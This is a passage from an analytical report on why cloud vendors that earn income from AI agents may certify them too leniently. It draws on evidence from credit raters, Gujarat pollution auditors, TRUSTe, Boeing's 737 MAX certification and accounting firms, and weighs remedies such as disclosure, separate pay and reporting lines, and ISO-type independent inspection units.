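The independent certifier is also too strict. It has no income from running the agent, but it gets no share of the agent's benefits either. It earns $20,000 if the agent passes and nothing if the agent fails, pays for none of the harm, and faces the same chance of blame and the same $2 million loss as the vendor. Its expected loss if the harm occurs is $600,000, so its threshold is $20,000 / $600,000, or 3.3%. It would reject an agent with a 5% chance of causing the harm, although approving that agent would produce an average gain of $500,000 for everyone combined.

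If the certifier received the same fee whether the agent passed or failed, its threshold in this model would be zero, because approval could only hurt it. Real certifiers that charge flat fees do approve applicants, partly because a certifier that failed everyone would soon run out of them. But needing applicants gives certifiers a reason to keep them happy, which is another conflict of interest.

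The model leaves out some useful choices, such as approving an agent on the condition that a person checks every refund above $50, which might reduce the harm more cheaply than refusal. The model also assumes that the vendor knows the chance of harm, but in practice the review is supposed to estimate it.

### Whether reputation corrects the bias

Vendors can reply that careless approval would badly hurt their business, and there is good evidence that customers care about safety. Millward reported Morgan Stanley's finding that companies making decisions about AI name security and trust as the biggest limit on their AI spending, ahead of the return on that spending. The bank estimated that large American companies spend $34–46 billion a year on usage-based tokens. Its main forecast was for this spending to grow about 30% over the next 12 months, and its optimistic forecast was for it to double.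 Greater trust would probably account for only part of the difference between the forecasts, which is roughly $24–32 billion a year, but even a small part would be worth far more to vendors than the income from a few dubious agents.

Security also helps attract customers who then buy other services. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, describes Jassy's flywheel as starting with features and security that attract companies to AWS. Competition may strengthen the incentive to use security to win customers. AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) describes AWS as betting on stronger safeguards and lower prices while Microsoft and Google close the gap.

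The threshold model makes the reply look even stronger. If the other original figures stay the same, the vendor reaches the right 10% threshold when blame would cost it $9.3 million instead of $2 million. AWS earned that much operating income about every 70 minutes in the third quarter. If a scandal cost it even 0.1% of a year's operating income, or $71 million, its threshold would fall to 1.4%. On these figures, a large vendor would be stricter than it should be if it expected customers to notice and punish its mistakes.

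Customers often won't notice that a review was lenient. A retailer whose agent pays the wrong people may blame its own refund rule, the developer or the underlying model before it thinks of the reviewer. Buyers who see only a badge also can't easily tell a strict review from a lenient one. A vendor can therefore profit from a reputation for strictness without being strict. Moore and colleagues argue that the American accounting profession often responded to scandals with changes that did more to make auditors look independent than to make them independent.

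Customers who do notice may be slow to leave. As of September 2026, Microsoft's business customers had committed to pay it another $677 billion under existing contracts, and 鲍 puts the equivalent figure for AWS at $578 billion. These totals cover far more than agents and don't prove that any customer is trapped, but they suggest that a scandal would take a long time to have its full effect on sales.

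Timing can also bias managers toward approval. A manager who rejects a popular agent disappoints a developer and loses sales that quarter, while the harm from approving it may never happen, or may come after the manager has changed jobs. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people who must choose between a certain loss and a chance of a bigger one tend to risk the bigger one. They therefore doubt that distant threats to an accounting firm's reputation can offset the immediate rewards of pleasing a client.

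A vendor's concern for its reputation probably does most to prevent dramatic failures that people can trace to an agent it approved, such as deleting a hospital's records. It should do much less to prevent thousands of small errors that customers discover separately, if at all. The vendor could then be too strict about the first kind of risk and too lenient about the second.

### How approval can become lenient without anyone lying

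In the model, vendors weigh the money deliberately, but approval can be biased without anyone doing so. Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among auditors and that unconscious bias is far more common. In the psychological studies they review, people who want a particular conclusion focus on evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. Professional auditors are vulnerable to the same bias. Moore and colleagues call the gradual build-up of pressures toward such bias "moral seduction", and they think most auditors believe their decisions are justified.

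An experiment supports the idea that people come to believe their own biased judgements. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that participants' ties to an interested party affected their private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

The accounting researcher Mark Nelson disagreed with the conclusions that Moore and colleagues draw for auditing, and argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Applying the theory to reviewers of AI agents is an extrapolation, but their work has the features that matter in the theory, including ambiguous evidence and an employer that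 benefits from approval.

Such a bias can easily affect the scope of a review. Suppose an employee proposes testing every agent for prompt injection. The employee has to justify the extra delay and expense for developers, while nobody has to justify leaving the review as it is. Colleagues can also raise honest objections, for example that the tests are immature or that buyers should do their own. If they accept these objections a little too easily, the vendor will issue certificates that accurately describe what was reviewed, but the review will miss an important danger.

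Pass marks raise a similar problem. Suppose that in a trial, 90 of 100 agents pass with a mark of 70%, but only 60 pass with a mark of 80%. Someone who hopes for a large marketplace will notice how many of the 30 extra failures come from missing paperwork, while someone worried about harm will notice the ones with weak access controls. Both may be describing the agents accurately. Microsoft does not disclose its pass marks, so outsiders would also find it hard to tell if it lowered them.

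Reviewers may be more willing to accept a developer's evidence than to produce the same evidence themselves. Moore and colleagues describe research in which people favoured their own interests more when approving someone else's proposal than when making one. Microsoft's programme has two such approvals. Claranet approves the developer's evidence, and Microsoft then approves Claranet's recommendation. An extra reviewer can catch mistakes, but everyone involved can also rely on someone else to catch them.

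A vendor's own agents pose a harder problem because the reviewers and developers work for the same company. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that even a superficial tie to one side changes how people interpret ambiguous information. If a document is missing, a reviewer might accept a quick explanation from a colleague but ask a rival developer for the document. The vendor has some reason to be stricter with its own agent, since customers are more likely to blame it when something goes wrong. But it also earns more from selling its own agent than from selling someone else's.

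After approval, the vendor has to decide when to suspend an agent that seems harmful. Moore and colleagues suggest that auditors who accept a questionable practice one year may accept a worse one the next year to avoid admitting their mistake. They propose making companies change audit firms on a schedule so that auditors do not keep judging their own earlier decisions. A vendor that recertifies an agent every year faces the same temptation. Concern for its reputation can even make the problem worse, because a suspension gives customers reason to doubt the original approval.

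A vendor can have responsible-sounding reasons to delay suspending an agent. It may want to reproduce the fault or hear from the developer first, since suspending a harmless agent would disrupt every business that uses it. But the retailer's agent makes about 20 wrong payments a day, so a two-week investigation would allow another 280. If the vendor set a deadline for suspension before it knew which agents would be affected, its staff would have less room to favour a profitable one.

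Bias can also affect how the vendor reports an incident. It could write that "a customer's refund policy contained an error" or that "an agent we certified paid 600 people the wrong refunds in a month". Both statements would be true, but the first makes the vendor's approval look irrelevant. Employees who believe the customer was at fault may choose the first wording without meaning to hide anything. In the threshold model, if this wording reduced the vendor's chance of blame from 30% to 10%, its threshold for later approvals would rise from 37.5% to 75%.

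## Evidence from other certifiers with a stake in the result

The case for expecting vendors to be lenient has so far rested on a model with invented figures and on psychology experiments. Bond raters, pollution auditors, website certifiers, aircraft makers and accounting firms have all made judgements in which they had a financial stake, and researchers and investigators have checked some of those judgements against other evidence. None of these certifiers was in quite the same position as a cloud vendor, so it matters which features each case shares with the vendor's.

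### When the rated company starts to pay

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so in the years between, bond issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

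*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. If bonds in general had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too, so the comparison with Moody's rules out most explanations of that kind.

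The average increase in S&P's ratings was about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This increase cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million. Jiang and colleagues found higher ratings only for bonds with greater conflicts of interest, which they identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

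A higher rating can still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Issuers that pay for ratings might also share internal figures, for example, and S&P might previously have rated their bonds too low without them. Leniency and better information could both have raised ratings. The link with fees somewhat favours leniency, since it is less obvious why S&P would previously have underrated the bonds that brought it higher fees.

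Microsoft's certification programme has changed in a similar way, with developers now paying Claranet for an audit that Microsoft used to fund. The bond ratings suggest that such a change could shift judgements slightly, which would matter mainly for agents near a pass mark.

The comparison with bond raters leaves out the vendor's main source of income. Microsoft can earn money for as long as customers run an approved agent, regardless of who paid for the review, whereas S&P earned a fee for rating a bond but nothing more when investors traded it. Researchers can also eventually check bond ratings against defaults, which are public, but a retailer has little reason to publish its agent's wrong refunds.

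### When the auditor stops depending on the client

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

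Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, checked pollution auditors' work by sending staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat their measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler exhaust, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal.

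Low prices were part of the explanation. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. An auditor who did the work properly would have had to charge more for a report that the client liked less, and some auditors apparently did not take the readings at all.

The researchers and the regulator then tried a different arrangement in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy while keeping average pay the same: the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000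 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This difference also complicates Moore and colleagues' view that most biased auditors believe their own judgements. A firm that reports differently depending on who pays it seems to have known, at least some of the time, what an accurate report would look like.

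Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants, where a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. The size of the estimate also depends on extreme readings from a few plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings.

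The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They had good reason to, since a central pool alone would still have let plants look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would have done little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. When the researchers added accuracy pay a year later, reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise it separately.

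In Microsoft's programme, as in Gujarat's old system, the company under review pays the reviewer. But Microsoft sends developers to Claranet, so they cannot shop around for a lenient assessor as Gujarat's plants could. The larger difference is that Gujarat's regulator, which received the reports, sold nothing to the plants' customers and helped to run an experiment that exposed the flaws in its own system. Microsoft, by contrast, may lose income when an assessor reports bad news.

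Agents would also be harder to re-check than chimney emissions. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same gas in the same way, but an agent's developer may have replaced the underlying model by then, and two competent testers could disagree about whether the agent made a good decision.

### Which firms seek a lenient certificate

Gujarat's plants had to be audited, but agent developers usually apply for certificates voluntarily. If the review is weak, the firms that most need to look trustworthy may be the most eager to apply, a problem economists call adverse selection.

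TRUSTe and BBBOnLine awarded privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with these seals were safer than others, using a sample of about half a million popular sites. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman was on that company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each website form and counted the messages sent to that address. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

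| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out when a seal should reassure a visitor. If *s* means that a site has the seal and *t* that it is trustworthy, the condition is

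> P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

A seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe's seal failed this condition, since about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had one, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have lowered the estimated chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. The pattern persisted when Edelman allowed for sites' popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

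Untrustworthy sites had more reason to apply for TRUSTe's seal than well-known, trusted ones. A famous shop gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while a site that plans to bombard its users with advertising might gain many new users. A demanding review would have made the seal harder for such a site to get, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Its rules also did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. Maxmoolah.com, a certified site that promised "free" gifts, generated 485 emails a week to a single test address. The seal could be accurate about a site's privacy policy and still mislead visitors who took it as a sign of good business practice.

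TRUSTe had little short-term reason to become stricter, because it charged sites up to $7,999 a year and collected nothing from those it refused. It revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. By its own account, none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to make changes before approval. This shows that the review had some effect, but it does not answer Edelman's objection, because a certifier can reject many applicants and still approve an unusually bad group. For example, if 20 of 100 applicants were untrustworthy and the certifier rejected 12 of those 20, 8 of the 88 certified sites, or 9%, would be untrustworthy.

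The problem grew over time. Edelman checked TRUSTe's old membership lists and found no untrustworthy sites among its 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than the 5.4% in the table because these lists include less popular sites.) The trend is approximate because Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour. It fits the idea that well-known early members such as Microsoft gave the seal a good reputation, and that later applicants benefited from it while visitors were slow to notice that the membership had changed. The same could happen to a vendor whose first certificates go to established developers.

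BBBOnLine required more of applicants than TRUSTe did. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three bad sites are too few to establish that BBBOnLine's seal was better than none, and Edelman's estimates for it are not statistically significant, but it avoided TRUSTe's clear failure. The stricter requirements led to a backlog of applications and a small membership. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

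Microsoft's "Publisher Attested" label most closely resembles the TRUSTe seal because it depends on a developer's own answers to a questionnaire. Full Microsoft 365 Certification should deter more bad applicants, since it requires evidence and a penetration test. Edelman's figures do not prove that fees caused TRUSTe's trouble, since an unpaid certifier that believed whatever applicants said might have attracted the same sites. TRUSTe also did not host the websites it certified, so it lacked a cloud vendor's second reason to want them to succeed.

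### When the certifier works for the seller

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the closest match to a cloud vendor approving its own AI agents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these "authorised representatives" were on the company's payroll, but their job was to represent the FAA's interests. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, such delegation is nearly universal in manufacturing. It is practical because a company's engineers usually know more about its aircraft than any government official does.

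The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors of that type.

An 18-month congressional investigation followed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, along with pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

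Business Jet Traveler described several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. Delegation worked insofar as someone with inside knowledge noticed a problem, but that knowledge stayed with the company that wanted to sell the aircraft.

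Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group, or about three in ten respondents, said they had encountered it more than once. In their comments, some blamed heavy workloads and schedules, and others said that acting as both an FAA representative and a Boeing expert could cause confusion.

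When Congress asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised another result, that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. He also testified that competitive pressure "never takes priority over safety". Boeing's chief engineer said that managers received regular training on how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response. If these statements are right, many representatives felt pressure even though they had a reporting procedure and their managers had training.

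The survey measured what people perceived, not how many wrong approvals followed. It also had no comparison group, and some outside assessors might report just as much pressure from their clients. Manufacturers use delegation so widely that the crashes cannot show it usually fails. Boeing's influence also extended beyond its own employees. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

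The case still weakens the argument that reputation keeps certifiers honest. Few failures are as dramatic or as easy to trace as a plane crash, so this is the kind of failure that concern for reputation should do most to prevent. Boeing also had a lot of business to protect. The MAX had become its best-selling jet, and Lion Air, the airline in the first crash, had ordered 201 of them as part of a $22 billion deal. These incentives did not prevent this mistake, though they may have prevented many others.

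Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee replied that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations were flawed. A cloud vendor could make the same defence after an agent caused harm, and the agent might in fact have met every written requirement.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation, but it required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and prohibited their supervisors from interfering with that work. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The employees who act for the FAA still work for the manufacturer, so the reform reduces pressure on them but does not end their employer's interest in the result.

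A Microsoft employee who reviewed one of Microsoft's own agents would be in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, but without a duty to a public regulator. The resemblance is weaker for Zendesk's agent because Microsoft did not design it and has no engineering decisions to defend, although Microsoft can still gain when customers use it.

### When the certifier sells other services

The main evidence against a strong effect comes from studies of company auditors. An accounting firm that checks a company's books may also sell it consulting, which gives the firm a reason to keep the client happy. Two papers from 2002 reached different conclusions about whether consulting fees weakened audits.

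Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for two signs that companies had manipulated their reported profits. One was a small earnings surprise, meaning a reported profit very close to analysts' forecasts. The other was large discretionary accruals, the accounting entries that depend most on managers' judgement, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay their bills. Companies that paid their auditor more for other services showed more of both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer.

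DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. They found no significant link between these warnings and fees for non-audit services, audit fees or total fees. In their view, auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain from pleasing a client.

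Both results could be correct, because they concern different decisions. When a company collapses without warning, investors ask why its auditor said nothing, but hardly anyone finds out when an auditor accepts an optimistic estimate of unpaid bills. In the threshold model, blame is more likely in the first case, so the same consulting income should distort the second decision more. The retailer's wrong refunds are more like the second case.

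Neither paper uses randomly assigned fees, so the results may have other explanations. A company going through a merger, for example, might buy more consulting and have unusual accruals for honest reasons. The measures are also imprecise. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that studies may find no link because going-concern opinions and accruals lack the statistical power to reveal one.

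Two decades of further research have not clearly shown that selling other services to clients harms actual audit quality. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reached this conclusion after reviewing studies based on company records. The studies do show that higher fees for other services go with lower perceived quality, and that tax consulting causes fewer problems than other services. Many cover years after American law restricted what auditors could sell to their clients, so those studies cannot show what would happen without the limits.

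A more recent idea is that selling other services distracts auditors even when they favour no particular client. *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* found that audit offices that emphasised this other work more had more clients who later restated their accounts, meaning they corrected published figures. The link held even among clients who bought very little besides the audit. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes related research by Beardsley, Lassila and Omer on 561 audit offices between 2004 and 2013. As audit fees fell, the firms concentrated more on other services, and restatements increased.

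Favouritism cannot easily explain mistakes in the accounts of a client that buys almost nothing from its auditor except the audit. Managers may instead have given their best staff to the firm's growing business and left the auditors short of time. Cloud vendors seem especially exposed to this problem, since certification is a tiny part of what they do and they earn tens of billions of dollars a quarter from other things. An overstretched reviewer could miss a fault in an agent that runs entirely on a rival's cloud, even though the vendor would earn no hosting income from approving it.

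The accounting evidence also applies to a developer that rents servers from Azure and seeks Microsoft's certificate. Microsoft then sells another service to the company whose product it evaluates, much as an accounting firm does when it sells consulting to a company it audits. Unlike the accounting firm, whose consulting income comes only from the client, Microsoft may also earn money from the developer's customers.

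### Payment, choice and ownership

The bond ratings come closest to isolating the effect of who pays. When S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its source of income changed, while its owners and most of its staff presumably stayed the same. The change raised ratings modestly, and only for some bonds. But paying may also have given issuers some power to choose their rater. Jiang and colleagues think issuers gained bargaining power when they started paying, and an issuer has more of that power if it can take its next bond to another agency.

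None of these studies isolates the effect of who chooses the certifier. In Gujarat, the choice of auditor, the way auditors were paid and the re-checks all changed together, and the effect was much larger than in the bond ratings. Duflo and colleagues explain why choice probably mattered. As long as plants could pick their auditors, a reputation for leniency brought auditors business, and an occasional re-check would have been a weak deterrent.

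Boeing shows how ownership can affect certification, but there is no identical aircraft certified by outsiders to compare with the MAX. Duflo and colleagues cite some indirect evidence from Griffin and Tang's study of a single credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex packages of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same owner, so how close reviewers are to the people who win business can matter as well as who owns the company.

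Microsoft appoints Claranet, so Claranet doesn't need a reputation for leniency to attract developers from a rival assessor. But it has a reason to be about as strict as Microsoft wants, because it needs to keep its appointment. Paying Claranet from a central pool, as the researchers paid auditors in Gujarat, would end its dependence on developers' fees but wouldn't change Microsoft's income from running approved agents.

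Outside testers could use Microsoft's programme to estimate how much hosting income affects certification. Agents that run on Azure or AWS can get the same badge, but Microsoft earns hosting income only from those on Azure. The testers could re-examine a random fifth of the certified agents in each group and count the faults that the original review should have caught. More missed faults among the Azure agents would suggest that hosting income is a cause. The testers would also have to allow for differences between the developers who choose each cloud, and for the automated evidence tool that Microsoft offers only on Azure.

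## How far certification must be separated from sales

If income from running agents biases a vendor's certificates, the vendor could reduce that bias and still both run and certify agents. Dunmore, an invented vendor, rents out a runtime for agents, takes 3% of sales in its marketplace, and sells 30 agents of its own. Its 40 certification staff review 2,000 agents a year, mostly from outside developers, at a cost of $10 million.

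Sales can influence these reviewers through ownership, income, control over staff, and the review of Dunmore's own work. A certifier is independent of sales only to the extent that safeguards block all four. Dunmore's shareholders own both businesses, so they gain whenever lenient reviews are profitable. Dunmore earns hosting and marketplace fees from an agent only if customers deploy it. Executives with sales targets can promote, dismiss or overrule reviewers. Reviewers may also have to judge one of Dunmore's 30 agents, or an outside agent that its engineers helped build.

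Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, reviewed its own work in the years before Enron collapsed in 2001. According to a U.S. Senate report, Andersen advocated an accounting method for the Raptors, a group of entities that Enron used to keep investment losses out of its reported profits. Andersen later decided that the method broke accounting rules, and the correction cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Enron's directors told investigators that nobody had told them about Andersen's repeated concerns about the Raptors.

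### Disclosure

The mildest measure is for Dunmore to tell buyers what it earns from each agent it certifies. Certifiers that follow ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, must already describe how they are funded and give general information about fees. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) lists these requirements clause by clause.

Disclosure leaves all four influences in place. It helps only if buyers can correct for the bias and reviewers don't become more biased in response. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can fail on both counts.

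Their experiment used 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Students acting as estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more the closer their guess was to its value. Other students, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers earned more from overestimates saw a prominent note under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full results.

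| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

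Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice was $4 higher. They earned about a fifth less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt biased advice was fair once the estimator had been warned.

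Students tended to undervalue the jars, so estimators who discounted inflated advice sometimes moved further from the true value. A later experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses, avoided this problem. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict. When Sah repeated the house experiment, disclosure again made advisers more biased but had little or no effect on how estimators used the advice. Across the original and the repeat, estimators still earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

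Disclosure does not always backfire. Sah's own experiments from 2018 found that it made advisers less biased in some contexts. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with results favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Dunmore's reviewers would rarely lie on purpose, so disclosure is likely to work less well for certificates than in those experiments.

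Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they would gain from it. The bad advice was followed by 52% of people when advisers kept quiet about their interest and by 81% when advisers disclosed it, partly because refusing then felt like an accusation. The effect weakened when people could decide in private or take time to think. A retailer's security team can usually do both, so it would probably feel little of this pressure.

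A buyer also can't adjust a badge for bias as it could a number. An estimator who distrusts a suggestion of $24 can guess $18, but a retailer who learns that Dunmore earns $300,000 from an agent has no estimate to lower. The retailer could restrict the agent's permissions, but it couldn't work out from the disclosure which ones to restrict.

### Pay, reporting lines and information

Dunmore could next bar sales managers from supervising reviewers and stop rewarding reviewers for sales. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by NATA, Australia's main accreditation body, describes a similar rule on pay in the standard for inspection bodies, which forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results.

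Bonuses and promotions matter much more than shares. If a reviewer owns $200,000 of shares in Dunmore, a company worth $50 billion, approving an agent that adds $3 million to its value makes the reviewer $12 richer. A manager with a $50,000 bonus for filling the marketplace has far more at stake. Banning staff from owning shares would do little if that manager still wrote the reviewers' appraisals.

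Information barriers add further separation. Dunmore would keep sales forecasts from reviewers and draft findings from sales staff. It would also keep developers' evidence from the people who build its own agents, because a developer seeking a certificate may have to disclose system diagrams and security weaknesses to a competitor. Under ISO/IEC 17065, such information is confidential. Even with these barriers, any reviewer will recognise the name of a large developer.

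Some banks have had to make a similar separation, between stock research and investment banking. According to *Disclosures About Disclosures*, there is substantial evidence that stock analysts at firms with investment banking departments recommend companies' shares too favourably, to help win banking business from those companies. In April 2003, ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over such conflicts. The settlement barred investment bankers from influencing analysts' pay, research budgets or choice of companies to cover. It also barred analysts from helping to pitch for banking work and required the firms to separate the two departments physically.

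*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less common after the settlement and related rule changes. Analysts whose firms had banking ties to a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares, although they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations. Recommendations also became less informative overall, so the reforms may have had a drawback.

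*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compares banks that were part of the settlement with banks that were not. Bias fell substantially at the settling banks but persisted at the others, even though industry regulators had introduced related rules for all of them. The settling banks had paid large penalties and had reason to expect close scrutiny. Separating pay and information can therefore reduce bias under a common owner, but Dunmore would probably need someone outside the company to enforce the separation.

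These measures protect individual decisions better than they protect the design of the review. Dunmore's chief executive could still weaken the review by refusing to fund tests for prompt injection, without any reviewer approving an agent improperly.

### A separate unit

Dunmore could move its 40 reviewers into a division with its own head to protect the review's budget and scope. Whether this would satisfy ISO depends on which standard Dunmore follows.

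ISO/IEC 17020 used to recognise three types of inspection body. Type A bodies were independent of the companies they inspected for. Type B bodies were separate units that inspected only for their parent organisation. Type C bodies could belong to a company that made the product and still inspect for anyone. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that ISO published a new edition in March 2026. The new edition kept type A and replaced B and C with a single category, "type non-A", according to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (2025).

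Under ISO/IEC 17020, a company whose inspection unit is not Type A must separate inspection from its other activities. A person who makes or maintains an item normally may not inspect it, although a scheme can allow exceptions. So a division of Dunmore could inspect Dunmore's own agents and still conform to the standard. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 17020" on a report would need to ask which type of body wrote it.

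Dunmore might also get to choose the type. European Accreditation (2016), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, advised that the scheme owner specifies how independent inspectors must be when certification relies on their work. If Dunmore owned the scheme, it would set the independence requirements for its own staff.

The requirements for type A are much stricter. NATA explains that a type A inspection body may not belong to a legal entity that designs, supplies, owns, uses or maintains the inspected items "or similar competitive items". Because Dunmore sells customer-service agents, its division could not act as a type A inspector of customer-service agents, even those built by outside developers.

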